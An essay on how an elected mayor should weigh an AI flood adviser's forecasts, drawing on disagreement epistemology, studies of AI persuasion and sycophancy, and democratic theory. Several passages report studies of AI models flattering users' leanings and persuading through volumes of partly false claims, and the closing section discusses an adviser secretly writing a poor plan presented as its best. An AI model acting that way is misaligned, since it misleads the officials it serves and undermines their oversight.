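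"How likely is a severe flood?" isn't a question for the AI system alone, because "severe" could mean water in the street or water in the bedrooms, and which depth counts depends partly on what people care about. The household question has the same problem, since how many accept depends on the offer, and someone has to decide what offer would be fair.

Even a plain verdict that the levee is unsafe can contain a value judgment. Suppose failing to act before a flood would be ten times as bad as carrying out an unnecessary buyout. The town should then act whenever

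10 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of the flood. That means acting at anything above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Suppose the AI system estimates the chance at 20 per cent. It could call the levee unsafe or safe depending on which threshold it uses, and a mayor who deferred to its verdict would be deferring to its values as well.

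The mayor can avoid most of this by asking a narrower question, such as "What is the chance that water reaches the ground floors on Elm Street within thirty years?" She then decides what counts as a serious flood and how likely one must be before the town acts. Some value judgments remain, because whoever built the forecast had to decide which doubtful readings to keep and how cautious to be about gaps in the data. She can ask for the forecast under more than one of these choices. If it rises from 18 to 22 per cent, the choice hardly matters. If it rises from 5 to 40, she can't treat the flood question as purely factual, and superiority in hydrology doesn't settle how cautious the town should be.

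### Who puts the parts together?

When the town can state its rule in advance, combining the answers takes no special skill. Suppose it will buy the homes if the river is likely to overtop the levee and most households would accept, and otherwise not. The town can sometimes reach the right decision even when one answer is wrong. If each true answer is as likely to be yes as no, either party alone reaches the right decision 77 per cent of the time. Giving each question to the party better at answering it raises this to about 90 per cent, and giving each to the weaker party lowers it to 68.

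But the clerk may reach a decision that both parties reject. Suppose the AI system expects a flood but thinks most households would refuse a buyout, while the mayor thinks most would accept but expects no flood. Both therefore oppose the buyout. The clerk defers to the AI system about the flood and to the mayor about the households, so under the rule, the town should buy.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, prove that this is a general problem. When questions are logically connected, as these are, no procedure can always give two parties the final say on separate questions, respect every unanimous judgment, and stay consistent. They leave open whether experts or unanimity will be right more often, which depends on how competent and independent the parties are. With the river town's numbers, the experts are more likely to be right, because there is a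 73 per cent chance that both conditions for the buyout hold. Unanimity would deserve more weight if both parties also knew something that the rule leaves out, such as that the state rarely approves buyouts.

Dietrich and List also show that the conflict disappears if at least one party adopts the other's judgments on the other's questions. If the mayor accepts the flood forecast before she forms an overall opinion, she will favour the buyout herself, and there will be no unanimous rejection to overrule. The two should therefore write down their answers about the parts separately, so that neither influences the other, and then exchange them before either recommends anything. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also lists the timing of independent judgments among the things a human-AI team has to settle.

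Often no such rule exists. Mills (2023), in *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy*, points out that democratic policy inevitably responds to many pressures, including popular opinion, and no list of component questions is likely to cover them all. Somebody then has to notice what is missing and recognise when the usually better party has made a mistake. This is a separate skill, and experimental evidence suggests that people often lack it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was stronger and to hurt when the AI was.

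Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, identify what goes wrong. They prove that if a person never overrules an answer on which she and the AI agree, the combination beats both of them only under two conditions. When she sides with herself against the AI, she must be right more than half the time, and when she sides with the AI against herself, it must be right more than half the time. They then examined seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and gave a final diagnosis. The combination beat both parties in three of the seven. The table shows two of the failures and one success:

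| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Doctors right when they sided with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Videos of bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

Campagner and colleagues suspect a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but stubbornness seems to have been the bigger problem in their own data. In the knee study, there were 238 cases in which doctors kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI had the right one, and only 21 in which they gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. The mayor could make the same mistake if she agreed to follow the AI system on floods and then made an exception whenever its forecast favoured the buyout.

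The mayor may still be the best person to combine the parts. Much of her job is weighing incomplete advice from several people, and she may notice that nobody has asked about the school. The AI system can check more combinations of forecasts, and it can apply a stated rule without favouring her promise, at least if nobody has told it about the promise. A town manager with no stake in the neighbourhood might do better than either.

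A person who is skilled at combining the parts of a decision would have a better record on whole decisions than their answers about the parts can explain. The mayor's answers about floods and households would lead her to the right decision 77 per cent of the time. If her decisions on similar projects had turned out well 90 per cent of the time, she would probably know something that the two questions leave out. She would then be the AI system's superior on the buyout as a whole, even though the two are equally good at answering the pair of questions that the decision was supposed to consist of.

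## How could either of them tell who is better placed?

One party can be better placed without either having good reason to think so. A mayor who had been right about 90 per cent of similar projects would have a good claim to be the better judge of the buyout, but only if someone had recorded those judgments. Similarly, a town might own an excellent flood forecasting system but have no evidence that it is excellent, in which case its mayor could reasonably doubt the forecasts.

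### Setting the dispute aside

Under the independence principle, you set aside your own reasoning about the disputed point when you judge the credentials of someone who disagrees with you. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, says the principle is meant to stop people from begging the question. Without it, the mayor could reason that the levee will hold, so the AI system is wrong to say it won't, so she can ignore the system. A non-expert could dismiss any number of experts in the same way.

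The rule covers the steps of your reasoning as well as your conclusion. Suppose you work out that each share of the restaurant bill is $42.87 before rounding. You can use that figure to dismiss your friend's answer of $45 if she accepts the figure, but not if she disputes it too. Similarly, if the mayor and the AI system agree about how high the river rose in the last flood and disagree only about the strength of the levee, the mayor can use the river's height to check how well the system reasons.

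You may also use facts about how you reached your answer. Christensen imagines that you did the sum on paper, checked it several times with a calculator and got $43 every time, while your friend says she did the same and got $45. Two people who check this carefully almost never get different answers, so something odd has probably happened, such as one of you joking or only pretending to check. You can rule this out for yourself more easily than for her, so you may stay confident. The mayor could reason like this if she had counted the signed offers three times and the AI system reported a different total. She can't reason this way about the flood forecast, because careful people often disagree about floods.

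Christensen lets a run of disagreements count against the other party, though this at first looks like the bootstrapping that Elga called absurd. In his example, 99 per cent of almanacs are right 98 per cent of the time, and the rest are right only 1 per cent of the time. You have separate grounds for being sure that yours is one of the accurate ones, but a stranger's almanac contradicts it. If the entries are yes-or-no facts and the errors are independent, there is a 60 per cent chance that yours is right about the disputed entry. If the two almanacs contradict each other three times in a row, the chance that the stranger's is an inaccurate one is over 99 per cent, and you can trust yours again.

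If the AI system contradicts the mayor about where the school is, who chairs the finance committee and when the town built the levee, she can conclude that somebody has loaded another town's files, because she has separate grounds for being sure she is right. A run of disputes about policy doesn't entitle her to a similar conclusion, because she has no such grounds there.

### Is anything left to judge by?

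If the other party disputes nearly everything you believe, the independence principle seems to leave you no basis for assessing them. Christensen describes a man in a foil hat who says most people are deluded and only those with foil hats can think straight. He disputes your sanity, so you apparently can't rely on it in assessing him. It would be absurd if you had to give way to him for that reason.

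Christensen replies that the independence principle tells you only how to assess someone. A second principle has to say what to do with the assessment, and he compares two candidates:

- You must move towards the other person's view unless you have independent reason to think you are better placed.
- You must move towards it to the extent that you have independent reason to think the other person is as well placed as you are.

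The first leads to scepticism, because you have no independent grounds for dismissing the man in the foil hat. Under the second, which Christensen prefers, he gives you almost no reason to change your mind, since you have almost no independent evidence that he is a good judge. The second also explains why Ann needs to concede less to Beth about abortion than about a restaurant bill. Christensen doubts Elga's claim that Ann would have no view of Beth's reliability if she set aside the whole cluster of linked questions, because Ann would still know that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments.

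Most people who reject the independence principle also face a version of this problem. If you have correctly worked out that half of a $71.20 bill plus tip rounds up to $43, your reasoning rules out every other answer. If you gave that reasoning full weight, you could ignore a roomful of mathematicians who disagreed, or the news that you had just taken a drug that impairs arithmetic. Anyone who takes seriously the possibility that they are mistaken has to set some of their reasoning aside.

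King suggests that when it is unclear which of two people is better placed, the unclarity itself casts some doubt on their beliefs. This is closer to the principle that Christensen rejects, and the man in the foil hat shows that it needs limits. But the mayor's uncertainty is different, because she has real evidence on both sides. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI system is good enough to be right in 80 per cent of their disputes about the river, and a 70 per cent chance that it would be right in only 20 per cent. Her overall estimate that it is right in a given dispute should be

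0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

so she should be 62 per cent confident in her own answer. If she were certain that the system was the worse judge, she could be 80 per cent confident.

### Biased judges of peerhood

The mayor needs some basis for her figure of 30 per cent. Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation that builds on King's work, argues that people can't be confident in how they rate themselves and others, because biases distort these ratings and people can't detect them by examining their own thoughts. Betts discusses overconfidence, the halo and horns effects (letting one good or bad quality colour our view of the rest), and confirmation bias in reading track records. A mayor might trust the AI system's hydrology because she admires its prose, or distrust it because the system once got a street name wrong. In either case, she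 would probably remember the disputes she won.

Betts concludes that people with real disagreements would do better to look for advice outside the literature on epistemic peers. I think this goes too far, since anyone who takes advice has to judge advisers somehow. His argument is strongest against someone who judges alone, from memory, about a belief she cherishes. A clerk who records the mayor's and the AI system's forecasts in advance and scores them later may also be biased, but the result doesn't depend on the mayor's memory.

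### Track records

Christensen's two diners know that they are equally good at splitting bills because a calculator has settled their earlier disputes. The river town gets feedback of that quality on only some of its questions:

| Question | When the town learns the answer |
|---|---|
| Will the state approve the grant by June? | by June |
| How many of the forty households will accept an offer? | within months, but only if the town makes offers |
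| Will the river overtop the levee within thirty years? | perhaps not for thirty years |
| Would the other policy have worked better? | never |

The quick questions can produce a track record, but a short one can easily mislead. Suppose the mayor and the AI system disagree on ten yes-or-no forecasts and the system gets seven right. If the two were equally good, the system would still get seven or more right by luck about 17 per cent of the time. Seventy out of a hundred would be convincing, but a small town might need years to settle a hundred disputes, and the provider might replace the model before then.

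For questions that take years to resolve, even decades of evidence may not be enough to tell who is better placed. Suppose the mayor puts the chance of a severe flood at 1 per cent a year and the AI system puts it at 2 per cent. The chance of thirty years without a severe flood is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent, on her estimate and 0.98³⁰, or 55 per cent, on the system's. Thirty years without one would therefore favour her estimate by only about 1.4 to 1.

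The town could instead test the AI system on past floods elsewhere, but the system may have read about them in training. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models 568 settled questions from Metaculus and flagged 27 per cent as questions whose answers the models had probably seen before.

The AI system has less to judge the mayor by. It can read her past predictions in the minutes, but some of those were promises or bids for support, and nobody recorded the ones she made in private.

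### Stated confidence

If both parties were well calibrated, the mayor could learn something from how sure each was. Spiro found that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The best systems now forecast far better than these, but a clerk can easily check for the same fault. She can ask the AI system how likely it is that most households will accept an offer and, in a separate conversation, how likely it is that most will not. If it answers 60 per cent and 55 per cent, the total is 115 per cent, so at least one figure is too high.

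A well-calibrated adviser can still be unhelpful. If the river passes three metres in one spring out of five, an adviser who says "20 per cent" every year is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling in which years the river will do so.

The mayor also cannot settle who is better placed by asking the system to rate its own answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had a model produce twelve solutions to each problem from a mathematics competition and then score them. The solution it scored highest was right 30 per cent of the time, while its most common answer was right 37 per cent of the time. A perfect judge choosing from the same solutions would have been right 57 per cent of the time.

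### Quality of argument

The mayor might prefer to judge the AI system by its arguments, but under the independence principle she can't use her belief that the levee will hold as a reason to discount its case for a buyout. She can check the parts that nobody disputes, such as the arithmetic and whether the reports it cites exist, and these checks are a much better guide than how persuaded she feels.

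Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. In their first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

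AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People barely noticed the false claims. The correlation between the share of claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had made things up was 0.05.

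The mayor may therefore feel that the AI system has made a strong case only because it has told her many things. She knows more about her levee than the participants knew about most of their issues, but that may not make her much harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

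She could ask for the best case for the buyout and, in a new conversation, the best case for the levee. If she finds both convincing, she can't rely on that to tell which is right. The clerk can also check a few claims at random. If ten out of 37 claims are false, checking five gives an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim.

People may also trust an AI adviser for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a donation with an AI chatbot or another person. Participants had no record of either adviser's accuracy, yet rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, and also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the two groups, perhaps because these chatbots were there to advise, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed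 theirs to raise money.

### Agreement among models

If ten different models recommend the buyout, the mayor should give their agreement less weight the more the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge, among other tasks, whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

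*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. The correlation on the main task was 0.39, which makes nine models worth 2.2 votes. A tenth would add almost nothing, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, while independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. The "right" answer here was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be ways in which models read sentences differently from people. That would still matter to a town whose models all read the same public hearing.

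The forecasting errors of Spiro's three models, each made by a different company, had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for human forecasters. The comparison is rough, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. But models also share mistakes on questions without surprises. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

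Liu's results give more support to relying on agreement. Choosing the most common answer among four models from different developers raised accuracy on the competition problems from 37 to 57 per cent, as high as a perfect judge could have reached. A wrong answer in mathematics can be almost any number, so models that make mistakes usually give different wrong answers. The gain was less than three percentage points on graduate-level science questions with a few fixed options.

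A yes-or-no question such as "Should the town buy out the homes?" is even worse in this respect, because it has only one wrong answer, so all the models that err will agree. The mayor would learn more by asking each model how many of the forty households would accept. If the answers are 12, 25 and 36, she knows not to rely on any of them, just as the six models' very different forecasts for Makerfield were a reason for caution. Three answers of about 30 would be better evidence than three answers in favor of a buyout, though the models could still be relying on the same outdated source.

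### Agreement with the mayor

An AI system's agreement with the mayor herself may be worth even less. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions of 30 kinds, including ones about investments and public policy. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with an AI model. The model gave 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it. It was about as sycophantic as the average of the 54 other models the researchers compared it with.

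The advice nevertheless moved people away from their initial leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and made them slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. The advice apparently contained enough new information to outweigh the flattery. Instructing the model to flatter more removed most of this benefit.

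So a flattering adviser can still be worth consulting, but the mayor should treat its agreement and its disagreement differently. Suppose she is as likely to be right as wrong, and the AI system agrees with her 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 70 per cent of the time when she is wrong. If it agrees, the chance that she is right rises only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56 per cent

If it disagrees, the chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25 per cent. An adviser that agreed equally often in both cases would give her no information. She also shouldn't rely on how sure she feels afterwards, because people in the experiment became more confident even about choices that depended on their own preferences.

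### How officials weigh algorithmic advice

Officials who receive algorithmic advice often seem to judge it by whether it agrees with them. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system (*'Just like I thought'*). The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations made no difference. If officers follow a system only when it agrees with them, they act as they would have without it.

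Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied the related problem of selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants in their experiments received predictions of how well teachers would perform. They were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so the bias came from how people chose which advice to accept.

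For *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers discussing families. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low risk scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they rarely changed the decision, and said the algorithm relied too much on historical data and lacked context.

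None of these people were elected, but a mayor could easily do the same. The caseworkers' complaint may well have been correct, since such a system is most likely to lack local knowledge. But it also lacks that knowledge when its score agrees with theirs. A mayor who discounts a flood forecast because the system has no record that the town moved its river gauge should discount it just as much when the forecast supports the levee. She can do this consistently by writing down, before she sees a forecast, which gaps in the data would lead her to distrust it.

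## What would peerhood, or its absence, change?

If the clerk's records eventually show that the AI system forecasts floods better than the mayor does, she should change what she believes about the river. Whether she should also do what the system recommends is a separate question.

She can suspend judgment about the buyout, but she can't avoid the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar case of a doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. If the doctor goes on investigating for days, she has in effect decided against surgery.

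A change in the mayor's belief therefore affects her decision only if it moves her estimate of the flood risk past the threshold at which she would act. If failing to act before a flood would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary buyout, that threshold is about 9 per cent. Suppose she puts the risk at 4 per cent. For simplicity, assume she ignores an inferior's estimate, averages a peer's with her own, as the equal weight view recommends, and adopts a superior's.

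| AI system's estimate | If it is her inferior | If it is her peer | If it is her superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4%, no buyout | 5.5%, no buyout | 7%, no buyout |
| 12% | 4%, no buyout | 8%, no buyout | 12%, buyout |
| 20% | 4%, no buyout | 12%, buyout | 20%, buyout |

If the system gives a figure of 12 per cent, the town needs to know whether it is the mayor's epistemic superior or only her peer, but if the figure is 7 per cent, the town has no practical reason to find out which of them is better placed to judge.

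### Replacing reasons or adding to them

A mayor who simply adopts the system's figure lets it replace her own reasons, a policy Lange calls "AI Preemptionism". The argument for it is that if the system has been right more often than she has, mixing her judgment with its figure risks making the result less accurate.

Lange rejects the policy, partly because even a very reliable authority can miss something that a non-expert knows. A system's excellent record makes this worse, since users may assume that the system has already accounted for their reasons. And if it gives a verdict without an explanation, a user who has dropped her own reasons has no basis for questioning the verdict.

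On Lange's alternative, the total-evidence rule, the system's output is a strong reason that the user adds to her own. She defers by default, but withholds or revisits her deference if any of four conditions holds:

| Condition | Example in the river town |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself | It has a good record on river levels, and the mayor asks whether Elm Street will sell |
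| There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | The clerk finds that its advice changes with the mayor's stated wishes |
| A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees | A hydrologist's estimate of the flood risk is half as high |
| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The mayor remembers that the town moved its river gauge |

An official with local knowledge would often meet the first condition and would meet the last almost every day. This is a weakness in the rule, because the mayor nearly always knows something the AI system doesn't, but most of it makes no difference to the answer.

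Suppose the system is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The town gets 84 right if the mayor overrules the system on 10 questions and is right on 7 of them, but only 64 if she overrules it on 40 and is right on 12. She should therefore ask whether her extra information is strong enough to reverse the system's verdict, a test that Lange's wording does not require.

She can often give the system the missing information and ask again, as Lange also suggests. Once the system has allowed for the moved gauge, she shouldn't adjust for it again. Preemptionism is right here, because if the system has all her evidence and weighs it better than she does, her own opinion adds nothing.

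Lange's rule is closer to preemptionism than its name implies, since a user who meets none of the four conditions just defers. If she truly weighed all the evidence, her own reasons would always have some influence, however small. But Lange also thinks few current AI systems have earned deference, because that requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice failures. A town that installed its system a few months ago can't yet show any of these.

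### What doctors do when an AI system disagrees

Medical ethicists have worked out the practical options in more detail than political theorists have. Pozzi and colleagues describe three:

- Deference: the doctor adopts the AI system's recommendation, because it is at least as reliable as she is.
- Overruling: the doctor has the last word. The European Union's AI Act and the World Health Organization's guidance both require that people be able to override such systems.
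- Second opinion: the doctor consults another doctor whenever the AI system contradicts her.

They test all three on an invented case in which a 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker would give no drugs and watch the patient closely.

If Dr Parker defers, she may neglect what the patient has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners. The system's accuracy also doesn't settle how much risk of bleeding is worth accepting to treat a clot. The guidelines on overruling let her override the system but don't specify when she should. Pozzi and colleagues point out that overriding a machine can be dangerous too. In 2015, five people were seriously injured on a roller coaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, after a person overrode its computerised safety system.

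This patient may not have time for a second opinion, and the second doctor might recommend a third treatment. The approach also requires a check only when the doctor and the AI system disagree, so it misses cases where they agree and are both wrong.

Pozzi and colleagues want doctors to find out where a disagreement comes from before deciding how to handle it. Dr Parker and the system may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or prioritize different outcomes. Both may even be cautious, one guarding against the clot and the other against bleeding. Dr Parker might then choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed.

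This is good advice, but it isn't enough, because a doctor who understands a disagreement still has to choose a treatment. A compromise isn't always an improvement, either. A levee raised half as far as planned could cost nearly as much and still be too low. The town would do better to proceed in stages, first making offers to families who already want to leave and counting how many accept. Pozzi and colleagues also favour incremental steps that let people keep evaluating the results.

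The search for the source of a disagreement carries over easily to politics, because dividing the buyout into component questions helps locate the disagreement. Second opinions may suit politics better than emergency medicine, because a council that debates for a year has time to get them. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) proposes that AI advisers debate one another before an assembly and offer dissenting opinions. But models tend to make the same mistakes, so the town should also hear from a hydrologist.

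Deference carries over less well from medicine to the town's decision. A later scan can confirm a diagnosis, and a hospital sees thousands of similar patients. The town will carry out one buyout or none, and will never learn how the other choice would have turned out. Even in medicine, as Pozzi and colleagues note, accuracy is a better measure of diagnoses than of recommended treatments, and a buyout is much more like a treatment than a diagnosis.

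Consent also works differently. Dr Parker's patient can refuse blood thinners, and the patient's own values can settle which risk to take. Patients don't need to elect their doctors because each can usually say no. The forty families and the taxpayers on the hill can't each choose their own levee, so somebody has to decide for the whole town, including residents who would have chosen differently.

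### "What makes you boss?"

According to one old argument, whoever knows best should have that power. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument's three claims: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Such a regime is called an "epistocracy". A critic can deny that questions of value have true answers, or that anyone has special knowledge of them. The political philosopher David Estlund instead disputes the third claim, that those who know the answers should rule.

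Replying to the economist Bryan Caplan in *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, Catholics would have a right to rule whenever Catholic doctrine was true, and a sufficiently powerful church could settle that question for itself. Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, many of them mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise.

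In *Why Not Epistocracy*, Estlund grants that moral experts exist and that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely, but he still rejects John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He argues that educated people may, as a group, have biases that outweigh the benefits of their education, and that a citizen can reasonably worry about this without being able to name the bias. A resident of the river town could have the same worry about the AI system, with better grounds than most, because researchers have found political leanings in language models.

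The mayor gives orders too, so she also needs an answer to Estlund's question. Landa and Pevnick (2019) point out that his defence of majority rule depends on nobody being permanently subject to the rule of particular others, and that representative democracy is a different arrangement. Estlund accepts that some people can legitimately be in charge. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) he says only that "because I know best" is not a satisfactory reason. The mayor has a better reason because residents chose her under rules that apply to everyone and can vote her out.

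Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, distinguishes obeying someone because she is an expert from appointing an expert to an office that people already have a duty to obey. If a town appoints the second-best candidate by mistake, she still holds the authority of the office. Viehoff argues that expertise alone could create a duty to obey only if people could reliably identify the expert, which they normally can't do in politics. Voters may still consider expertise when choosing an official, as may an official when choosing an adviser. So the mayor could be the AI system's epistemic inferior on every question about the buyout and still be the one entitled to decide.

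Whether an AI system that reliably governed better than elected officials should replace them depends on why democracy matters. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman argues that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to hand power to such a system. Valuing democracy for the sake of equality may not rule this out either, because a machine doesn't live among people as a social superior. Another defence of democracy is that people governed by AI would no longer see the laws they live under as their own work, though Lechterman leaves open how much this should count.

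In a 2021 survey that Lechterman cites, 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. But a bare majority wouldn't meet Estlund's test, because he asks what reasonable people on all sides could accept.

### Aims and means

Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, offers a way to use expertise without giving experts the final say. In a passage quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017), he asks citizens to choose society's aims and legislators to devise the means. He defends this kind of reliance on others in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019) by pointing out that people depend on doctors and mechanics every day without grasping the reasons behind their advice. He also argues in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015) that a division of intellectual labour gives even the least powerful citizens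 more control than they would have if everyone voted on everything.

Christiano's division of labour gives citizens the choice of aims and leaves the means to others, including elected legislators. In the river town, citizens would choose what to protect, and the mayor would help work out how to protect it. An AI system could most plausibly do better than the mayor at that second task, so the division of labour threatens her job more than it protects it.

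The mayor keeps some of her job because voters don't fully specify their aims. Those who elected her to save the neighbourhood didn't say whether they meant the houses or the company of their neighbours, or how much they would give up for either. If the AI system finds a cheap site where all forty families could live together, someone has to decide whether moving them there would save the neighbourhood or destroy it. The mayor can make that decision and answer for it at the next election.

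Citizens also need to know whether the chosen means are serving their aims. The town could help by publishing the AI system's forecasts instead of sending them only to the mayor's office.

### When the official is badly wrong

Critics of Estlund reply that incompetence can disqualify someone from power even if competence doesn't entitle anyone to it. In an extract on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher Jason Brennan agrees that his sister-in-law, a dietitian, may not force him to follow her diet. But he bases his case for epistocracy on something closer to an "anti-authority" claim. According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that uninformed and irrational citizens should not be allowed to vote.

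Christiano accepts a narrower limit. He says a democratic decision loses its authority if it violates citizens' equal standing, for instance by taking away their right to vote, their basic liberties or a minimum income. Viehoff adds that authority sometimes includes the power to bind people by mistaken orders. If authority lapsed whenever an official made a mistake, everyone would obey only the orders they already agreed with.

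Three cases show how far the reply reaches:

- The mayor chooses the levee although the AI system puts the flood risk at 20 per cent. Even if she is wrong, her mistake is not evident, because reasonable people could weigh that risk against the loss of a neighbourhood differently.
- She orders staff to leave tenants off the evacuation list. Nobody needs a flood model to see that this is wrong, and the staff should refuse.
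- The river is rising, the AI system and the city engineer both expect it to overtop the levee tonight, and she will not order an evacuation because of an election the next day.

The third case is the hardest for a defender of elected authority, since the error is factual and could kill people. A serious and evident error is a good reason for someone else to step in, but not necessarily the AI system. If the mayor loses her claim to be obeyed, the power to act passes to whoever the law names, such as a deputy or the state's emergency service, who can then use the system's forecast as evidence. The error must also be evident to people who can check it, because otherwise the AI system alone would be deciding when the mayor had lost her authority.

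### What developers tell their models

An AI adviser may face the same problem when it calculates that the levee will fail but the official it works for knows things about the town that the AI doesn't. Developers have published rules for such cases.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) tells the company's models not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when they are confident in their reasoning. One reason it gives is that current models can cause harm through mistaken beliefs, flawed values or "limited understanding of context". For everyday instructions, it compares the model to a new employee. If an airline tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather, the assistant should assume there is a sensible reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays. If the river town told its system not to discuss buyout prices with residents, the system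 could assume that negotiations were under way.

This benefit of the doubt shrinks as the possible harm grows. Under Anthropic's rules, a model can voice its concerns and then respect the decision, but it need not take part in a serious ethical violation and can refuse as a "conscientious objector". In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi quotes a further rule that a model should either help as well as it can or make clear that it is holding back. So an adviser that opposes the levee may write the best plan it can or openly decline, but it may not write a poor plan and present it as its best.

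These rules separate what the adviser believes from what it does, much as the mayor should separate her own beliefs from her actions. The adviser can carry out her decision without lowering its estimate of the flood risk. If she told it to delete that estimate from the council's briefing, it would have much less reason to give her the benefit of the doubt.

OpenAI gives a different reason for a similar rule, which is that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Its *Model Spec* (2025) uses a "chain of command" to settle conflicts between instructions. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models should follow this chain even when some people might disagree with the result, and should not pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own.

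The town can give its system more context, such as the minutes, the gauge's history and the casework, and each addition weakens the argument that the system should defer to the mayor because its context is limited. The argument from autonomy stays as strong however much the system knows. Anthropic also relies on this kind of argument when it tells models to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview.

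Neither company's ranking depends on who won an election. Anthropic's models generally give more weight to the "operator", the organisation that sets up the product, than to the user. If a vendor writes the river town's system instructions and the mayor only types questions, the vendor is the operator and she is an ordinary user. A town that wants its elected officials to be in charge of the system has to give them control of those instructions.
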